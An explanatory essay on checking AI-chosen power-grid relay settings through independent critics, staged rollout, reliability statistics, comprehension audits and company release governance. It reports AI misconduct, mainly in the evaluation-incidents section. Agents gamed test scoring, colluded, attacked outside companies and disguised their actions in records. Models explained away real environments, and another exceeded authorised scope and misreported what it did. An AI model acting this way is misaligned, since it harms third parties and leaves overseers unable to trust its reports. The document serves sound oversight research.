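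Carro and colleagues saw something similar in panels of AI judges. They gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about a topic and others a false one, then had them discuss a debate in groups of three. Outnumbered judges often gave in. Those who were right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time. Making the panel agree on an answer reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and panels of seven were no better than panels of three.

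Panels that combined different models did better. In groups of seven, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges were also told to take on different personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from using different models.

Critics that see each other's verdicts may also repeat each other's mistakes. In the panels of three copies of one model, when the judges did not have to agree, those in the minority changed their answer during the discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the majority.

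Suppose each of two critics wrongly approves 2% of bad plans. If they work separately and their mistakes are independent, both approve about 0.04% of bad plans. If the second critic can see the first one's verdict, and wrongly approves 40% of the bad plans that the first has approved, both approve 0.8%, 20 times as many. An operator who tested each critic alone would not notice this increase.

The grid operator can therefore choose a critic from a different developer and start it afresh for each plan. Like an independent human team, the critic should work from the settings and the grid's own records, without seeing other agents' messages or a history of what the engineers have approved. It should look for the most serious fault and say how an engineer could confirm it. If it finds none, the engineers carry on with their other checks. If it raises a serious objection that they can neither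 confirm nor rule out, they should refuse the new settings and keep the old ones.

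## Deploying in stages and learning from outcomes

The relay settings could pass every proof and every critic's review and still fail on the real grid, because those checks all rely on a model of the grid. Staged deployment tests the settings on the grid itself, starting with a small area. It doesn't require anyone to understand why the settings work, but each trial has to be small enough that a failure would be bearable.

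### How medicines win approval without an explanation

Doctors have long relied on observed results. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses both examples to defend unexplained AI advice in medicine. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of such AI, but calls London's argument the best objection to its position.

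Doctors can prescribe such drugs responsibly because trials have shown what the drugs do in people. In the United States, a developer must first send animal data and a trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency has 30 days to let the trial begin or to impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops it. The FDA's *Step 3* describes how the trials then grow:

| Phase | People who take the drug | Duration | What researchers want to learn | Drugs that move on |
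| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | What dose people tolerate, and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety, and how to design the next phase | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, and its less common side effects | 25–30% |
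| 4, after approval | Several thousand patients | Varies | Safety in ordinary use | |

Together, these shares mean that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Many of the others don't work well enough. Even so, experts evidently learn much less than they need to know from laboratory and animal tests.

Even the first phase can expose too many people at once. In London in 2006, researchers gave six healthy volunteers a new immune-stimulating drug, TGN1412, at a dose that animal tests had suggested was safe. According to *TGN1412*, severe reactions began within minutes, perhaps because the drug's target in people differs subtly from the one in monkeys. All six needed intensive care and survived. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* notes that they received the drug simultaneously. If the researchers had treated one volunteer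 and waited a day, they would probably have harmed one person instead of six. European regulators issued new guidance in 2007 and revised it after a volunteer died in another trial, in Rennes, in 2016.

#### What appears only after approval

MDedge reported that most trials supporting a drug approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Rare or slow harms may therefore appear only when far more people take the drug. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. HealthDay reported that 32% of them later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (a prominent warning on the label) or a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

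Drugs that reach patients faster may need more safety action later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early based on indirect signs of benefit. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), though the study did not compare them with cancer drugs that had ordinary approval. The FDA acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, and on 24 of the other 39. Looking for harm may have uncovered more of it, or the FDA may have asked for those analyses when it was already worried about a drug.

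Most of these problems led to a warning rather than a withdrawal. Only three of Downing's 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons. In Canada, 22 of the 528 drugs approved from 1990 to 2009 left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons, according to *How safe are new drugs?* Regulators can tolerate learning about problems late partly because one patient's bad reaction doesn't cause the same reaction in the next patient. In a power grid, by contrast, one relay's error can overload the lines next to it.

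### Four stages for the relay settings

The grid operator could still follow the same pattern. In this invented version, the region has two million customers and 2,000 relays, with about 3,000 faults a year spread evenly over the relays.

| Stage | Limit on exposure | Duration | Stop if | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | No relays | 1 year | The new settings would have cut off more customers than the old ones in any major disturbance | None needed, as the old settings never left the relays |
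| One substation | 20 relays, 20,000 customers | 1 year, including a winter and a summer peak | Any relay opens a breaker without a fault, or fails to open one when it should | Restore all 20 relays within 10 minutes; practise every three months |
| A tenth of the region | 200 relays, 200,000 customers | 2 years | The same happens, or any outage spreads further than it would have under the old settings | Restore all 200 within 30 minutes; practise twice a year, once with the main communication link switched off |
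| The whole region | 200 more relays every two months | 18 months, then permanent monitoring | The same happens anywhere in the region | Restore one batch or all of them; practise before each new batch |

In the first stage, the AI system has no control over any relay. Engineers replay each real fault in a simulator with the settings the system proposed and compare the result with what happened. They can compare 3,000 faults a year without putting customers at risk, but the comparison is only as accurate as the simulator.

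For the second stage, the engineers need a substation that the rest of the grid can do without. The relays around it keep their old settings and can cut it off from the grid. Without that barrier, a mistake in the 20 relays could spread to the others and affect more than the limit of 20,000 customers.

The tenth of the region should be one connected area, since the engineers mainly want to see how the new settings behave next to each other. It should also include some difficult territory, such as an exposed coast. An operator eager to finish might choose the area with the best weather and the newest equipment, and would learn very little there.

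The engineers should write the stopping rules before each stage begins, because after a year of good results and a lot of spending, people can usually find a reason to dismiss one bad result. Control-room staff should be able to apply the rules without asking permission. OpenAI adopted such a rule for its research systems in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, the process that triggered it stops, even if nobody has proved that the danger is real.

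Practicing the rollback matters because a plan that exists only on paper may fail when people need it. Each relay keeps the old settings in its memory, but an engineer still has to reach it during a storm. The old settings also go out of date as the operator builds new lines and demand grows, so someone has to recalculate them every year. Restoring them could take up to ten minutes at one substation and half an hour across a tenth of the region, by which time a cascade may be over. A rollback therefore mainly protects customers from a second failure, and protection from the first depends entirely on the limit on exposure.

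The procedure takes five and a half years, and most customers go without the better settings for much of that time. The delay does modest harm if the settings would prevent only a few outages a year, but it would be harder to accept on a grid that already fails often.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the new settings fail in a share p of faults, and each fault is an independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and for large n it is very close to:

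3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, because a rate of 0.1% would produce no failures only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 3 in this "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use the rule when a clinical trial has found no case of a particular side effect.

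| Faults without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed on the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | About 10% | One substation for a year |
| 600 | 0.5% | A tenth of the region for two years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | The whole region for a year |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | The whole region for a thousand years |

The two small live stages together cover 630 faults. If a flaw makes the settings fail in one fault out of 100, the engineers have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one failure before they extend the settings further. The chance is only 6% if the flaw makes them fail in one fault out of 10,000. Staged deployment catches frequent failures while they can do little harm, but it misses most rare ones until everyone is exposed.

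Even these figures are optimistic, because faults are not independent. Forty faults during one windy night are closer to one trial than to 40. If the region has three severe storms a year, five years without a failure give the engineers only 15 trials of how the grid performs in one, and the settings could still fail in as many as 18% of such storms.

Repairs complicate the count further. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a program whose developers tried to fix a fault after every failure. Nearly twelve times as much testing increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If the engineers change the relay settings after a failure, they can't simply add the earlier clean results to the later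 ones.

#### Disasters that must not happen once

Suppose the grid operator will accept no more than one regional blackout in a thousand years. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, from the operating record alone, it would need 3,000 years without a blackout, or 300 years on each of ten identical grids. A blackout during that time would be the kind of event that the stages were supposed to prevent.

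Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. If someone starts with no knowledge of how reliable a system is, and it then runs for a time T without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is:

T ÷ (T + t)

The odds of another clean period as long as the first are therefore even. After five clean years, the chance of 30 more is 5 ÷ 35, or about 14%. This estimate is too pessimistic for the relays, since the engineers already know a good deal about grids. But Littlewood and Strigini show that when the requirement far exceeds what anyone can test, nearly all the confidence has to come from what people believed beforehand. Civil aviation rules, for example, require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

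In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers now allow far more simulated tests, but doubts about the test equipment and how it judges success limit what those tests can prove. They think that an organisation that cannot prove that a system meets a requirement can decline to deploy it, or openly accept a weaker requirement as a political decision about risk.

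Near misses are some evidence about disasters that have not happened. Engineers on a power grid, for example, can count how often relays act late without causing harm. If each relay is late in one fault out of 1,000, and a blackout requires three late relays at once, the chance of a blackout is one in a billion per fault, assuming the delays are independent. But extreme cold could slow all three relays, so the true chance might be thousands of times higher. Frequent near misses are a good reason to stop the deployment, but their absence is much weaker evidence that a blackout is almost impossible.

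### When good results stop being a guide

The statistics are reliable only if later conditions resemble earlier ones. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) discusses a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Critics conclude that results from trials of AI systems transfer to new places less well than results from drug trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the algorithm and its training data, and that a system with a plausible explanation can fail in the same way. They seem to be right about explanations, but a hospital or grid operator still has to compare its own conditions with those of the trial.

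On the grid, two mild winters may precede a severe one, or a new wind farm may change the direction in which power flows. The deployment also changes conditions. While a tenth of the relays have new settings, neighbouring relays with old settings can limit the effects of a mistake, but in the last stage those neighbours get new settings too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical bounds on the risk from AI agents that carry out long tasks, warns that such bounds depend on assumptions that the audits behind them do not test, and can change substantially if those assumptions change.

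A stage can also reveal only the harms that appear before it ends. A two-year trial has about a 10% chance of including a once-in-20-years winter. For medicines, half of new boxed warnings came more than seven years after the drug's introduction, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. A failure can also occur during the stage without anybody noticing it. For example, an engineer who checks only for blackouts will miss a relay that opened two seconds late. When a study reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long.

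People can learn from failures only if they can repair or at least absorb the damage. Restoring the old settings won't repair a wrecked transformer or bring back someone who died when a ventilator lost power. Irreversible harm is possible even at one substation, so the engineers should make sure the hospital there has its own generator before they start.

Finally, the system has to behave the same way in a trial as in normal use. The relay settings do, because they are fixed numbers, but an AI system that keeps choosing new settings might not. It could behave well only because it detects a trial, or take more risks because it treats nothing in a trial as real. Each new set of settings is also untested, so the operator is collecting evidence about the system that chooses them. By another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas, someone who starts out ignorant and sees n successes in a row should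 expect the next attempt to succeed with a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten safe sets, that is only 92%. Even if the operator limits how far each set may depart from the last, it cannot assume that the eleventh is safe because the first ten were.

### A test is already a deployment

Staged deployment begins with a test that is supposed to put nobody at risk. In 2026, however, AI models still under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the real systems of outside organisations.

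In July, OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through a shared internal service and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

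Some of the agents also tampered with the evidence, disguising some of their actions in roughly 7% of the records that METR examined, always on a small scale. METR's conclusions are limited because its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Still, the basic finding means that people who judge a system by its test results have to protect the record of those results from the system.

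Anthropic then searched its own evaluations. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one incident, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs.

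Anthropic found the three incidents in late July, although the earliest dated from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, in records that its first search had missed. Anyone counting failures in these tests before the July search would have counted none, and the rule of three would have given a reassuring bound from that wrong count.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, revising its initial description of the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model had stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, which had looked encouraging in July. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same record, it usually continued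 the attack. The model may have stopped the first time by luck, which is possible with any single good outcome.

Anthropic also says that its testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never set a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since built such tests, and newer models took harmful actions in them about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the worst of the earlier models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

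Configuration mistakes explain only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that a Claude model also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a UK AI Security Institute test that deliberately gave it internet access. People learn more about a system from realistic tests, but these tests also give the system more ways to do damage.

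Anthropic concludes that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other place where its models run. For the power grid, this means the advice-only stage needs its own exposure limit and stopping rules. The AI system should run on computers with no connection to the relays and receive copies of the grid's data through a one-way link. Engineers should try to break that separation before they switch the system on. Close monitoring also takes computing power. eWeek reports that OpenAI expects its new monitoring to add about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs alone.

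### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks the first AI system powerful enough to kill everyone will differ from everything people tested before it. People can study weaker systems safely because those systems could not kill everyone even if they tried. The more powerful system will have options that the weaker ones lacked, so tests of weaker systems don't show how it will behave when it has those options. If it behaves badly, nobody will survive to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky doesn't regard the problem as impossible in principle. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

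He considers the reply that people could deliberately create the dangerous problems early, in weaker systems. He thinks this would help if they foresaw all the problems, reproduced them faithfully and found solutions that still worked in the stronger system, but he doubts they would manage all of this. Some problems may also hide others, since a system that has learned to look safe would conceal whatever else was wrong with it.

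In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that people have to get the critical try right, but objects that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that people can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. He expects abilities to grow gradually, with training continuing throughout, so that no system has to make one enormous leap from safe conditions to dangerous ones. A system also can't easily hide its abilities until the decisive moment, because training favours systems that do impressive things. Before any system can do something overwhelming, people will have seen other systems do something slightly less overwhelming. Researchers can also study deception in advance and, if they solve it, move on to the problems it would have hidden.

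Their disagreement is largely about the size of the last step. On the grid, the operator can make that step smaller by adding 200 relays at a time. This works if the danger grows with the number of relays, because engineers would then see bigger local outages as a warning before a regional one. It works badly if the danger has a threshold. For example, a cascade might be unable to cross the region while at least a third of the relays have their old settings, but cross it easily once fewer do. Every batch up to that point would look fine. Smaller steps would then help only if the engineers know roughly where the threshold is or can see signs that they are close to it.

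The incidents of 2026 support Christiano on one point, because serious failures did come before any catastrophe and developers responded to them. Anthropic added tests and monitoring, and OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. Yudkowsky's doubts about artificial tests also look reasonable. Anthropic tested for these failures only after they had happened, and when it recreated one of them, it could not be sure that the models would behave the same way outside the simulation. None of the models involved was capable of the catastrophe Yudkowsky describes, so the incidents can't show how large the last step will be.

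Christiano has another worry, which applies even if he is right about everything else. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving the underlying problem, so they may never see failures that force them to solve it. He thinks this makes the problem "vastly harder" for institutions, though not for scientists. The grid operator could be in the same position after four good years, with fewer outages for its customers and no failure for the engineers who wanted to wait to point to. If the last step can't be divided and could black out the region, those four years are weak evidence about it. The engineers would then need a separate reason to believe that a cascade could not spread, such as barriers between districts that still work when every new setting is wrong.

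## Testing the reviewers and giving outsiders the power to stop a system

Human review is under the most strain at AI companies, where AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work, but the definition does not require that person to understand the result.

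Mistakes in this work can be hard to undo. If developers notice that a bug in the training code has affected a new model, they may have to retrain the model to remove the effect. Meanwhile, the model may be helping to write and check the code for the next one. Some researchers say they have already lost track of the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who sometimes realises that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", and an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

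### How a comprehension audit works

Planted test cases measure whether reviewers catch known flaws, while the comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose tests whether people understand the work they approved. The unit of work is a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model learns. It may have taken hundreds of AI agents to produce, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it. An audit has five steps:

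1. Auditors choose a contribution. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or new, or because there are signs that nobody reviewed it closely.
2. They study the code, the experiments and the records of decisions, without telling the people responsible.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has too little time to learn what it should already know. If the team doesn't meet them in time, the contribution goes on hold.
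4. They question the team for up to about ninety minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must also say when an answer rests on something they learned after they approved the work.
5. They grade the team's understanding and publish a report inside the company.

The team has to understand some parts of the work more deeply than others:

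| Required depth | Parts of the work |
| --- | --- |
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, where nobody has to know more than the industry in general does |

A team passes if each question gets an adequate answer from at least one member. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the gaps are in a less critical part or arose because someone left. A team with even one critical gap fails. The company must then hold back every system that depends on the contribution, even from internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw what it has already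 released.

The team can appeal to a review board, but the hold stays in force during the appeal. Failing doesn't affect anyone's performance review, so people have less reason to bluff. No AI company has tried the procedure yet.

### Signs that reviewers are stretched

Bodkin and colleagues looked for evidence of declining attention in 2,135 public code repositories of AI projects. They compared the first three months of 2024, before programmers commonly used AI agents, with the nine months to June 2026. The median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by 183%.

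People still reviewed about 80% of the proposed changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, though that gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Reviewers' comments fell more sharply. By June 2026, reviewers made 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as reviewers had made in early 2024, and 46% as many on the others. Some of the others were probably AI-assisted too, since the researchers could detect only AI use that left a trace. For 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share that a person reviewed fell from about half to below 30%.

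Reviewers may be working as hard as before, but on far more code than they can cover. If a typical contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and receives 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments rises by about 30%. This estimate is crude because it combines a median with an average. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had fewer mistakes, or that AI reviewers had already caught them. None of these figures measures understanding directly, which is a reason to test it by asking people questions.

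### How many audits it takes

Suppose that a share f of a company's contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors choose n of them at random. As with faults on the grid, the chance of a clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ, so to have a probability d of finding at least one failure, the auditors need 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ to be at least d. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, n is ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75), or about 16.01, so they need 17 audits. Bodkin and colleagues report the numbers in the table, except for the first row, which was calculated with the same formula.

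| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter can therefore reveal that a company no longer understands much of its own research. They are much less likely to find rare gaps. If only 1% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have about a 16% chance of finding any of it. Even if all 17 teams pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%, with 95% confidence.

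The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only 60%, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 29 audits for the same 99% chance.

Random audits are a way to judge a company, but they can miss most individual failures. If a company completes 400 contributions a quarter and nobody properly understands 100 of them, 17 random audits would catch about four of those 100. The other 96 would go ahead unless the company responded by looking further. If a particular contribution could cause a catastrophe, the auditors should select it deliberately.

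Auditing everything would take a lot of expert time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. At that rate, the imaginary company would need about 36 full-time auditors, each with a specialist's expertise in the field, to cover all 400 contributions. The company's staff would spend only about seven hours per audit, so the shortage of qualified auditors is a bigger obstacle than the disruption to the company.

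### What a team could pass without knowing

Teams might learn to rehearse their answers. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and the proposal gives an invented example of a team that describes its design well but fails when an auditor asks a follow-up question. Nobody knows whether real auditors would catch real teams. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if nearly everyone passes the pilot, the results won't show whether the staff understand their work or the examination is too easy. The organisers could find out by giving volunteers two days to study a contribution they had no part in and then auditing them too. If the volunteers pass as often as the people who did the work, the audit mostly measures preparation.

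Letting a team pass if at least one member can answer each question suits large projects, but it can hide the fact that the person who approves the system doesn't understand it. At Boeing, some employees knew that MCAS depended on a single sensor, but the chief project engineer who approved its redesign did not. A team that included those employees could have passed a comprehension audit. The auditors should therefore question whoever signed the approval with no colleagues in the room.

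A team can also understand its work but judge it badly. Under the proposed grading rules, an error of scientific judgement leads to a recommendation rather than a failure.

The exemption for the model's internals is harder to repair. Bodkin and colleagues include it because nobody can fully explain why a modern AI model behaves as it does, so every team would fail without it. But it also covers the understanding that the grid's engineers lack. They could pass the audit by explaining how the AI system searches for relay settings, which faults they simulated and what the results were, even if they had no idea why the settings work. Passing would mean that they know what their evidence is, which is valuable, since Boeing's senior managers did not know theirs. The engineers would still have to decide whether that evidence is enough. The exemption also depends on what the industry understands,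 so if understanding declined everywhere, teams could know less and still pass.

Bodkin and colleagues say that approval is meaningless if the reviewer does not understand what is being approved. That is too strong for work with an exact specification, because a proof checker can verify such work. The claim is more convincing for most AI research, where nobody can write down exactly what a good result would be.

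Finally, a company that stops work after a failed audit may lose ground to a rival that never holds audits. OpenAI's published safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a law that requires audits of every leading developer and prevents developers from choosing their own auditors, because auditors chosen by a developer may depend on it for income or access.

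### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Auditors can call for a halt, but the company's own leaders have to enforce it. At OpenAI, the *Preparedness Framework* determines who decides whether a dangerous model goes ahead. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, from three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. For each ability there are two thresholds, "High" and the more dangerous "Critical". A new model goes through these steps:

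1. Staff test what the model can do and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff report on the safeguards. The group then recommends a release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
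5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot veto a release. OpenAI specifies that its leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Employees can raise concerns and ask for a summary of the test results, but they can't delay a release either.

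Only the board can overrule the chief executive. According to a progress report by OpenAI (2025), the board's committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. In Baum and Laux's terms, the board has a switch rather than a gate, because the chief executive's decision stands unless the directors intervene. To use that power, directors must be well informed and willing to act quickly. If nobody can explain a model's behaviour, they may have to choose between a confident executive and a committee that can report only unexplained test results.

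#### Internal use comes first

Companies have usually used a model internally before anyone decides whether to release it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a sequence of research in isolated environments, then monitored internal use, then release. An approval stage just before release comes too late to prevent any harm the model does earlier, as in the evaluation incidents of 2026.

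The framework addresses this only in part. It covers agents for internal use if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. A model with High cyberattack ability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. If a model has a Critical ability, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

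In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it the same month with stronger safeguards. Under the framework, the company that wants to sell such a model also sets the threshold, designs the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough.

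OpenAI has since added to these rules without changing who decides. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, applies to much smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The remaining risk has to be acceptable before OpenAI approves further development, internal use or release. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" for its most serious risks.

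OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that review should start earlier, during training. It argues that a developer should have to document the safety of any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument about the risk, based on evidence, like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

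### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a big improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

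OpenAI could refuse this model based on what it did, without an explanation of why. The second fault, misreporting its own actions, was a strong reason to refuse, because it weakens every other check that relies on the model's account.

This was a real refusal of a product the company wanted to sell. But refusing hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. A company with nothing else to offer would be under more pressure to approve. We also learn little from the case about false acceptances, because a model with a fault that no test covered might have gone on sale.

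The two tests may also be less informative next time, because developers who keep adjusting a new version until it passes could be teaching it only to pass those tests. They would need new ones, ideally written by people who had no part in the repair.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could provide such tests and would have less to lose from a delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he committed his company in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same within days.

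In October, *An update on independent evaluators* described how Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access. Anthropic compared this to the access of examiners who work inside a bank. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of them, an investigation of whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls and whether their reasoning would reveal it. These are the main terms of the two largest known teams:

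| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and approved staff |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
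| Who decides whether work continues | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The other agreements at OpenAI are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, choosing its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

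Critics told NPR that this falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". At Boeing, the people who knew about the test pilot's slow reaction never told the regulator, and an outsider who could talk only to approved staff might not have heard of it either.

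What employees say is also hard to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off during a training run. Apollo Research can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research regards this right as essential. It gives OpenAI a reason not to stay silent, but if OpenAI does, readers would learn only that something is missing.

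OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. A visit of six weeks or four months is too short by that standard, though a first pilot may reasonably start small.

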